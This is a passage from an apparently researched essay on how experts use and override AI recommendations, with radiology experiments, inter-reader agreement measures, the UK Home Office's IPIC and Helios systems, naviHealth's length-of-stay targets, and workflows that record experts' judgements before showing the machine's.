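Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a disease near zero, and did harm when they put it in the middle of the range. They helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out a disease less accurate.

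To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They work with odds, p/(1 − p), and with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Their model is

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(first odds)

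An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (b = 0.26) and kept most of the weight on their own (d = 0.88). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The ideal reasoner would raise the estimate to 50%, while the average radiologist would raise it to about 30%.

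Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect". It doesn't seem to come from open distrust, since only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. Automation neglect also can't explain why participants sometimes did worse with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who gives her own view full weight (d = 1) and the AI too little will still do better with the AI than without it, because she always moves in the right direction, though less than she should.

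The harm comes from a second mistake, called signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's output as new evidence, even though they had looked at the same X-ray and had already taken part of that information into account.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is well above the 10% base rate, and if its figures are reliable, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, she learns nothing new from its figure and should stay at 40% or perhaps go lower. A radiologist with the average weights who treats the AI's figure as new evidence goes up to about 50%, even though it was lower than hers.

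The data contain the same oddity. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who could see it gave higher probabilities on average than those who couldn't, while an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones. Of the three models that Agarwal and colleagues compared, the one that included both mistakes fitted best by a wide margin. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis, but that model is also the only one of the three that reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions.

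The overlap is greater still when the expert produces the image that the AI analyses. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports an experiment in which 20 operators made ultrasound scans of the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' biopsy recommendations were no more accurate after they saw its output (69.2% against 69.8%). An operator who chooses a poor view may get a poor recommendation, and if she treats it as a second opinion, she will be overconfident.

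Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. That would avoid both mistakes, but it would also leave no one with an occasion to disagree with the AI. They add that many more cases would suit a radiologist working with the AI if radiologists could learn to use its predictions properly.

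Few chest diseases have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced specialists. A radiologist who dissented because they noticed something all five had missed would count as wrong. The results held up under several other definitions of the correct answer, but those also relied on radiologists' opinions.

### How experts can make both errors

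The same expert can under-use good advice and give in to bad advice. If she can't tell which recommendations are right, she may move a little towards all of them. She will then correct too few of her own mistakes when the system is right and spoil some correct judgements when it is wrong. A way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones would help her, but telling her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, only exchanges one error for the other.

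In the mammography simulations, wrong advice swayed radiologists in a third of cases or more. One likely reason for the difference in effect size is the form of the advice. Dratsch's radiologists saw a category on the same scale they had to use and could adopt it unchanged, while Agarwal's saw a probability and had to set a slider. Dratsch also began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists grounds for trust. None of these experiments varied the format alone, so this explanation remains a guess.

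The evidence on experience is also mixed. In both mammography simulations, experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better, though far from completely. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists did better on average with the AI, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They cite another in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. That makes sense, because an expert who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI.

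### Whether explanations protect a correct view

An explanation might help if experts yield to wrong advice because they can't see what is wrong with it. In Pesapane and colleagues' simulation, heatmaps cut the errors roughly in half. When radiologists saw altered advice first, they followed it in 36.1% of readings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The rate at which they abandoned a correct first reading fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. The least experienced radiologists improved most, with their rate of following altered advice that they saw first falling from 41.7% to 20.0%.

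Heatmaps may not help as much in a clinic as they did in the study. The heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists may have improved partly because they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had more practice with the system.

The other reason is that the researchers created the errors by altering the recommendation after the AI had produced it. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, as seems likely, they would sometimes not have matched the recommendation, and an alert reader could have noticed. A real error gives no such clue, because a model that mistakes a scar for a tumour will highlight the scar. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible heatmap neither shows that the reasoning behind it was sound nor prevents over-reliance. Romeo and Conti's review suggests the same.

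Dratsch suggests other remedies in *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The chest X-ray experiment bears on the first two, because Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities, received an introduction to the algorithm and studied 50 example cases. They still did worse when the probabilities were in the middle of the range, where it matters most that readers know the system is unsure. A probability may show an expert how confident the system is, but it doesn't show how much of her evidence the system has already used.

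### When readers agree more with each other

Besides whether experts disagree with the system, a hospital may want to know whether they still disagree with one another once they all use it.

The share of cases on which two readers agree is a poor measure, because they will agree on many by chance. Two radiologists who each recall 10 of 100 women, chosen at random, would agree on about 82, since both would leave most women alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

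κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. If the two radiologists agree on 88 women, κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* gives the usual labels: 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two readers.

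Ahmadzade and colleagues had 14 radiologists assess the mammograms of 65 women with and without AI. Among general radiologists, kappa (a measure of agreement) for breast density, which is graded in broad categories, rose from 0.50 without AI to 0.81 with it. Breast specialists improved less, probably because they were more accurate to begin with. Kappa here appears to measure agreement with the study's reference answers rather than among readers, but Ahmadzade and colleagues also report less variation among readers with different levels of experience when they used AI.

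*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) found no such change. Six readers scored the scans of 100 men on PI-RADS, a scale of how likely a significant cancer is. Agreement between the readers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. Their ability to tell men with significant cancer from the rest also hardly changed, going from 0.86 to 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

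The readers revised so few scores that agreement could hardly have changed. Each of the six readers scored a scan alone and then immediately again with the AI, and together they made only 35 changes in 600 readings. Residents made 19 of these, readers with intermediate experience 9 and experts 7. Ponsiglione and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same software in which agreement on high scores did rise, from 0.22 to 0.36. That study left time between the two readings, so its readers may have been less attached to their first scores.

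When readers did change a score, they moved it in the right direction 11 times out of 23, which is no better than chance. They lowered a high score 15 times, and 5 of those scans showed a significant cancer. They raised a low score 8 times, and only 1 of those 8 scans did.

A rise in kappa alone doesn't show that readers have become more accurate. Suppose half of 100 scans show disease, and two readers each classify 80 correctly, with independent errors. They agree on about 68 scans, and kappa is 0.36. The hospital then buys a program that classifies 70 correctly, and both readers start to copy all its answers. Kappa rises to 1, but each reader now gets 10 more scans wrong.

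A hospital may reasonably value consistency in itself when readers grade breast density, because density is a visual grading that no biopsy can settle. For cancer, it needs to know who was right. The most informative cases are those the program got wrong. If readers now agree with each other more on those cases and are right less often, they are copying the program's errors.

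## Why experts who disagree may not say so

An expert can follow a recommendation she disagrees with. The radiologist who knows about the biopsy may be sure that the software has marked a scar, yet recall the patient because objecting would take ten minutes she doesn't have, or because her department head dislikes overrides. Experiments in which doctors read scans with AI mostly leave out these pressures. A participant can reject the advice by moving a slider or picking another category, which takes little time and has no professional consequences.

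At work, speaking up is a choice with costs. Let q be the chance that an objection changes the decision, V how much the expert values that change, and K what objecting costs her. She speaks up if

qV > K

Suppose a clinician would spend an hour getting one patient's decision right, and thinks an objection has a one in four chance of working. She will object if doing so takes less than 15 minutes. This calculation is crude, since some people object on principle even when they have no chance of succeeding. But it shows that an organisation can silence its experts without forbidding dissent, either by making objections time-consuming or by ignoring them.

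It helps if objecting takes some effort, because people with only a vague unease won't bother. But this is a poor way to select good objections. A caseworker with a good reason and forty files waiting may stay silent, while a colleague with a poor reason and more time objects.

### The effort of rejecting a recommendation

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to select people for immigration enforcement steps, such as preparing their removal from the country. It applies fixed rules, not machine learning, and a caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes what the tool's training manuals require. The group obtained partly redacted copies through freedom of information requests.

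A caseworker must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one. Under the rules for removals, she chooses the reason from a drop-down menu, where the only option the Home Office left unredacted is "reason not listed". She can also explain in her own words in an optional box. She must then update other Home Office records so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. If she is unsure and puts the case on hold, she must give a reason for that too, and one of the options is to refer the case to a manager.

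The removals rules also give her 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International counts this among the "design nudges" towards acceptance. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since an acceptance leads to action that the Home Office may not want to delay. Even so, it leaves her less time to correct a hasty acceptance than a hasty rejection.

Another manual covers people whose applications failed under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. It tells caseworkers to review the data in IPIC and other systems before they change a decision but, according to Privacy International, does not explicitly tell them to do so before they make a decision.

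The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that staff are encouraged to reject a recommendation when they consider the action inappropriate, and that they have no targets for how many they accept or reject (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework systems. Accepting may therefore create more work later than rejecting does, even if the first click is easier. Finding out which is quicker would require timing caseworkers doing both.

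The Commissioner accepted this description of the tool, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, not whether caseworkers felt free to reject recommendations.

Privacy International had asked in *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when they face "punishing targets" and backlogs. The Home Office's denial doesn't fully answer that question, because even with no target for acceptances, a target for the number of cases completed would favour whichever answer is quicker.

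The manuals say that reasons for rejection help to identify problems in the rules or the data. This is sensible, but the form lets caseworkers accept a recommendation without giving reasons, so the Home Office learns nothing from those who have doubts and accept anyway. It could also ask for reasons for a small random sample of acceptances, which would make the effort of accepting and rejecting more equal and show whether anyone had looked at the file. A statement on behalf of affected clients, quoted by Privacy International, says that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, but this doesn't show whether the officials had thought about the case.

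Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office used to review the GPS tagging of people on immigration bail. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues, among other things, that human review is so inadequate that some decisions may be solely automated, in breach of data protection law. The group wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported the same month that the ICO was investigating the claims. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision.

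### When an objection has nowhere to go

The effort of objecting matters less to an expert who believes that somebody will act on what she says. Helios, another Home Office system, shows what can happen when nobody can act on an objection. It is a watchlist system for border control, introduced in October 2024. Unlike IPIC, Helios doesn't recommend enforcement steps, but officers rely on its records when they decide whom to stop for further checks.

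Before Helios, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had to report errors to the original data's owner, but ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* found that they had no dedicated system for doing so. The Home Office also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to tell whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer correct those records.

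The Home Office acknowledged that staff may have left some errors unreported because they didn't know how to report them. In October 2025 it introduced a temporary reporting system for border officers. By March 2026 it had received more than 6,500 reports and removed around 5,000 incorrect records. A manager who had judged the watchlist by the number of complaints in its first year could have concluded that it was fairly accurate.

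In the formula, q was close to zero for the officers who sent those 87 requests, although they probably didn't know it. Once people learn that their reports lead to nothing, even a short form is too much trouble to fill in.

### Targets tied to the algorithm's prediction

An organisation can discourage disagreement much further by judging staff on how closely their decisions match the system's. The best-documented case is naviHealth, a company owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth that manages care after hospital for American health insurers. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated it using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

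naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and predicts how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. Case managers, many of them trained therapists, run the algorithm, gather the medical records and recommend either more care or an end to payment. A physician reviewer makes the final decision. A case manager who thinks that a patient needs longer must therefore persuade someone else, who usually hasn't met the patient.

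In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm allotted a total of 100 days to ten patients, they could stay for a total of 101 days.

Because the target applies to the total, a patient who goes home early makes up for one who stays longer, but a single long stay can still be enough to miss it. One case manager whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the 1% allowance about four and a half days. Ross and Herman also describe a patient whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the predicted discharge. If one of the 27 stayed 16 days longer than predicted, the total would rise by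 3.5%, enough to miss both the 2022 and 2023 targets. To get back under 1%, the case manager would have to cut more than 11 days in total from the other 26 patients' stays.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that staff could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for filing documents late and for missing her performance goals, which included length of stay. She and two other former case managers said the company refused most of their requests for longer stays.

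UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives staff incentives to use it that way. It said medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's coverage criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors would look into the reasons for a missed target, and that nobody applied the target to an individual patient's care.

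In its reply, the company disputes how managers used the target but not that it existed. The internal documents support the 3% and 1% figures, but the claims about discipline come mainly from a few former employees, one of whom the company had dismissed. The presentation that listed the 1% target also showed that the case managers it covered had met the target early in 2023 but had risen above it by the summer, so they didn't always comply. Even if a supervisor accepts every good explanation, the case manager has to explain only the stays that run long. She has the same kind of unequal burden as the IPIC caseworker, but she may also risk losing her job.

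Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict algorithm to cut off care they still needed. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled that federal law preempted most of their arguments but let claims for breach of contract and good faith go ahead, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). An October 2026 article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, adds that a magistrate judge ordered the company in March 2026 to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. The court has not yet decided whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected patients.

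### Standing with superiors

In internal messages from 2021 that Ross and Herman obtained, several naviHealth employees complained that reviewers had overruled them on seriously ill patients, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and told the employees to keep documenting their cases as well as they could.

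That reply amounts to asking staff to keep objecting, despite the consequences for them, while admitting that their objections may have no effect. A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document in a case. If the company was unaware, the objections had reached a supervisor but gone no further.

Former employees also said that when a case manager repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date, managers asked whether she needed retraining. That question is sometimes reasonable, because someone who constantly overrides a good tool may well have misunderstood it. But asking it after a certain number of overrides, without checking whether they were justified, treats disagreement itself as a lack of skill. A case manager who wants to seem competent to her superiors then has a reason to save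 her objections for the worst cases, so she would raise fewer of them even if she disagreed just as often.

One naviHealth training document told case managers that if a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, they should say that the algorithm's projections came from a comparison with similar patients, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said that the document was meant to draw out evidence. The question can bring out missing context when it is asked sincerely, but when it is used as a rebuttal it puts the whole burden of proof on the nurse, who can describe her patient but has no access to the data on 6 million other patients.

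The former employees objected to managers who treated the software's predictions as deadlines, not to the software itself. Several said that it helped them understand what patients were likely to need, and one supported it because most patients want to get home quickly.

### Legal liability

A doctor may also worry about how an override would look in court. If she overrides the software and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can point out that the right answer was on her screen. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can at least say that she used the hospital's system as intended.

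Suppose a clinician expects a wrong override to cause her three times as much trouble as wrongly following the software. If she considers only the trouble to herself, she will override only when she is more than 75% sure that the software is wrong. At 60% she will follow it, although overriding would be better for the patient if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Her expectation affects her decision even if it is incorrect, because she has to decide before any court does.

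Liability can also discourage a doctor from writing down her doubts. Suppose she writes "I think this mark is a scar" but recalls the patient anyway because the software advised it. If courts blame doctors for following advice they had reason to distrust, her note is evidence against her. Her safest course may be to follow the software and write nothing. A hospital that asks for written dissent therefore needs to tell its staff who may later read it and why.

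Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, likewise urge clear policies on the responsibility and liability of people who use AI tools to make decisions. In their study, 35 medical staff from six health organisations decided whether patients in 12 simulated emergency cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Participants decided correctly more often with an AI summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. Participants were sharply divided over the recommendations. Some liked to check their own decisions against them, while others thought they lacked nuance and could bias their judgement.

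Clinicians in the second group are the most likely to have objections, but in an emergency they have little time to raise them. Nobody can sue them over simulated cases, so an experiment that uses such cases can't show how much the fear of liability would change their decisions. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite research in which ophthalmologists disliked a decision-support system's safeguards against bias because they added steps, such as justifying certain decisions. Safeguards meant to make doctors think may therefore give them another reason to agree with the system.

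### What a low override rate can mean

An override log doesn't show whether staff agreed with a recommendation or silently complied with it. If they override only 4% of recommendations, a manager can't conclude that they agree with the other 96%, because the deterrents described above all lower the override rate without changing what anyone believes.

naviHealth's target shows how misleading the numbers can become. If payment stops on the predicted day and the patient leaves because of it, her stay matches the prediction. A table of predicted and actual stays would then make the algorithm look remarkably accurate, when in fact the company had made the prediction come true. If those stays later entered the database, the algorithm would also predict similar stays for future patients.

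Similarly, patients who don't appeal an insurer's denial don't necessarily agree with it. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of these denials, but more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. People presumably appeal the denials they have the best chance of overturning, so the same success rate can't be assumed for the rest. Some of the patients who didn't appeal were too ill or couldn't face the paperwork.

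### What a high override rate can mean

Doctors do the opposite with hospital prescribing software, overriding most of its warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. This shows that people don't always defer to a machine, particularly when they see many warnings a day and can dismiss each one with a single click, but it isn't evidence that they consider every warning they override.

Suppose a hospital's software gives 100 warnings, of which 10 are important and 90 are not. Two doctors each override 90 of them.

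| | Important warnings overridden | Unimportant warnings overridden | Total overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor who reads the warnings** | 2 of 10 | 88 of 90 | 90 |
| **Doctor who dismisses them by habit** | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 90 |

The two doctors have identical override rates. The first is using her judgement well, and the hospital should fix the software. The second is ignoring nearly everything, including nine warnings that could have prevented harm.

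Asking doctors for a reason would help only if the reasons were specific. A pharmacist can check "The patient has taken both drugs for six years without problems," and a programmer may be able to use it, but "Benefit outweighs risk" fits almost any prescription. If the software offers a menu, a hurried doctor can choose the first option every time, and the hospital will have a reason for every override without learning why any of them happened. An option such as IPIC's "reason not listed" is also uninformative unless the person fills in the optional box.

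### How to tell agreement from silence

To interpret a low override rate, an organisation needs to know how often its experts would disagree with the software if they hadn't seen its answer. It can estimate this from a random sample of cases. In each one, staff can hide the recommendation until the expert has given her decision, then reveal it before anyone acts on the case, so that good advice can still be used.

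Suppose caseworkers at a child-protection agency override their software's recommendation in 4% of cases. In 200 randomly chosen cases with the recommendation hidden, they reach a different conclusion from the software in 40, or 20%. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between about 14% and 26%, so caseworkers disagree with the software far more often than they override it.

Silent compliance accounts for only part of the gap of 16 percentage points, since some caseworkers will have changed their minds or never formed a view. To measure that part, the agency can take a second random sample, of recommendations that caseworkers accepted in the ordinary way, and ask them in confidence whether they thought the recommendation was right. If they say no in about 10 of every 100 cases overall, the original 20 divide roughly into 4 overrides, 10 cases of silent compliance and 6 in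 which the recommendation changed the caseworker's mind or she had no view of her own.

The confidential question works only if caseworkers trust that their managers won't see individual answers. At a company that disciplines people for departing from the algorithm, they would have good reason to say they agreed. The blind sample is less vulnerable to this problem because a caseworker who can't see the recommendation doesn't know which answer would please her manager. She could still guess if she has used the tool long enough to know what it usually recommends.

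A high override rate calls for a different check, in which pharmacists rate a random sample of warnings as important or unimportant without knowing what the doctors did. The hospital can then compare the override rates for the two groups. The careful doctor in the table overrides 20% of important warnings and 98% of unimportant ones, while the doctor who dismisses warnings by habit overrides 90% of both. Important warnings are rare, so the hospital should include extra ones in the sample, or it will have too few to tell the two doctors apart.

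## Collecting the expert's judgement before showing the machine's

A hospital that hides the machine's recommendation in a random sample of cases learns how much disagreement is missing from its override log. It could also hide the recommendation in every case until the expert has entered her first judgement, which the pivoting procedure for correcting a group's average also requires. The hospital would still have to decide what happens when the expert and the machine conflict. The expert could reconsider, a second expert could decide, or the software could alert the first expert only to serious conflicts.

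### Four workflows

When the recommendation comes first, the radiologist opens a scan that already carries the software's marks, reads it and signs. The hospital stores the marks and her final judgement.

The expert reads the unmarked scan and enters a provisional answer, which she can't erase later. The software then shows its marks, and she keeps her answer or changes it. The hospital then has a record of her first answer, the software's marks and her final answer.

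**Independent judgements with a tiebreaker.** A radiologist and the software each classify the scan without access to the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the scan and decides.

The expert first reads the scan without any marks from the software. If she calls it normal and the software rates it as highly suspicious, an alert appears and she accepts or rejects it. Otherwise she sees nothing from the software.

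Suppose a radiologist working alone would disagree with the software on 15 of 100 scans. The software alone would flag 10 of these as suspicious, and she alone would flag the other 5. If she saw the software's answers first, she would change hers to match on 6 of the 10 and 3 of the 5.

| Workflow | What the hospital can see afterwards | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation first** | 6 overrides | The 9 disagreements she gave up |
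| **Expert first, then revision** | 15 disagreements, 9 of which she gave up | Whether she saw something new or simply deferred |
| **Tiebreaker** | 15 disagreements, and which side the second radiologist took | Whether the first radiologist would have changed her mind |
| **Alert on conflict** | 10 alerts, 6 of which she accepted | The 5 scans that only she found suspicious, unless the software stores its ratings of those too |

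Without a record of experts' first judgements, even a large change in their behaviour is hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the software's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. As with any override log, these figures don't show whether the radiologists had come to agree with the software or were deferring to it more often despite disagreeing.

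### What happens when experts commit themselves first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when radiologists saw its output from the start and on 89% when they judged first. The gap looks small partly because most findings are absent from most images, so everybody agrees on those. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start included it in 71% of their diagnoses, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

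The eight who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those that conflicted with it. This may have protected them a little from bad advice, but also led them to reject some good advice. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the other group, and 94% of the time when the AI was right, against 96%. With so few participants, these differences are only suggestive. The AI alone was more accurate overall than either group.

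Judging first also seemed to make radiologists less inclined to look into a conflict with the AI. When they saw something that the AI had not flagged, they said they would consult a colleague in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the group that saw the AI's output at once. Those rates are uncertain too, but they suggest that an expert who has committed herself to a judgement may keep her disagreement without having anyone examine it, which makes her dissent less useful. She may also resent the extra step. The radiologists who judged first found the AI useful on 17% of images, against 36% in the other group, although both groups took about the same time.

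Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's doesn't always make experts more reluctant to change their minds. In Pesapane's mammography simulation, radiologists gave up correct first readings about as often as they followed wrong advice that they had seen from the start.

An earlier experiment suggests that the benefit may come from time to think rather than from the first judgement itself. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants which ingredient to replace in a photographed meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. These obstacles are called cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual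 decisions.

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions reduced the share of participants who followed it from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Over all questions, participants were right 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without them, which is not a significant difference. The three forcing functions also did not differ significantly from one another, so for accuracy alone, the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first judgement to a 30-second wait. A hospital that wants to know about dissent does have a reason to prefer the recorded judgement, since a wait leaves no record of what the expert thought.

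*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more recent randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors making diagnoses used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

With a chatbot, the doctor can influence the machine as well. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for an assistant that invites clinicians to paste in their own assessment before it analyses the case. As the title indicates, this can make the advice better or worse. If a doctor pastes in a wrong diagnosis and the assistant repeats it, she may mistake the repetition for an independent opinion. A hospital that wants independent judgements should therefore store the doctor's assessment but withhold it from the model until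 the model has answered.

### Letting a second expert break the tie

The tiebreaker design doesn't require anyone to judge when to trust the machine. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls it the hybrid confirmation tree and compares it with the ordinary advice workflow on ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four datasets concern skin cancer or growths in the colon. The rest cover deepfake videos, news headlines, reviews of hotels, beer and books, and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested.

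The tiebreaker design was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

No real tiebreakers took part, however. Berger and colleagues took answers people had given without AI and calculated what the design would have produced for every possible pair of people. A real tiebreaker might know that a colleague and the machine had disagreed, and might try harder or guess which answer was the machine's. Only 150 of the 1,229 people were dermatologists or endoscopists (doctors who examine the colon with a camera), so the result comes largely from people without professional expertise in the task.

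To explain the gain, Berger and colleagues looked at cases where a person's own answer conflicted with the machine's, about a third of the total. When the machine's advice was right, people adopted it in 34% of these conflicts. This share is the correction rate, or hit rate (HR). When the advice was wrong, they adopted it in 20%, which is the loss rate, or false alarm rate (FAR). For four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer the rates by comparing people who received advice with others who did not.

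Let p be the accuracy of each person working alone and m the accuracy of the machine. If all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tiebreaker design is

pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)mp

and the accuracy of the advice workflow is

pm + p(1 − m)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p)m × HR

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right, the second those where only the person is right, and the third those where only the machine is right. The workflows differ only in who resolves a disagreement. In the tiebreaker design, a second person must get the case right, while in the advice workflow, the first person must respond correctly to the advice.

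Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the machine 85%. The table shows how much each situation contributes to final accuracy.

| Who is right at first | Share of cases | Advice workflow | Tiebreaker, independent errors | Tiebreaker, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.68 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Only the person | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.056 |
| Only the machine | 0.17 | 0.058 | 0.136 | 0.121 |
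| Neither | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Final accuracy** | | **0.834** | **0.912** | **0.857** |

The advice workflow is less accurate than the machine alone, mainly because people reject two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. The tiebreaker design would reach an accuracy of 0.912 if tiebreakers were right 80% of the time whether or not the machine was right. In the datasets, they were right in 71% of conflicts when the machine was right but in only 47% when it was wrong. With those rates, the design's accuracy is 0.857, barely above the machine's.

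Human and machine errors overlap, because a blurred image or a skilful fake is likely to mislead both the machine and the second person. In some datasets, people were less than 80% accurate to begin with, which lowers both rates, so the gap between 71% and 47% is the sign of overlap. The figure of 0.857 is only a rough correction, because it is still calculated as if the first person's errors were independent of the machine's.

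### When the expert is right and the machine is wrong

The overlap matters most when the person who disagrees with the machine is right. In the advice workflow, people who were right kept their answer in 80% of conflicts with wrong advice. In the tiebreaker design, the second person sided with the machine in 53% of such conflicts. When the machine was wrong, the tiebreaker design was about 12 percentage points less accurate than the advice workflow and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. The tiebreaker design did better overall because the machine was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases the design was about 10 points more accurate than the advice workflow.

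An independent reading therefore preserves a dissent but does not ensure that it prevails. The radiologist who knows that the marked region is a biopsy scar no longer faces pressure to agree with the software, because she never sees its answer. But a second radiologist who receives only the image may make the same mistake as the software and take the scar for a tumour, and the first radiologist would then be outvoted. The hospital could tell the second radiologist the first one's reason, but the second reading would then no longer be independent.

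An organisation could instead try to make experts better at taking advice. Berger and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory to show what would have to change:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The measure d′ shows how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for a person who adopts both equally often. The measure c shows reluctance, and is positive for a person who tends to reject advice whatever its quality. At rates of 34% and 20%, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take any.

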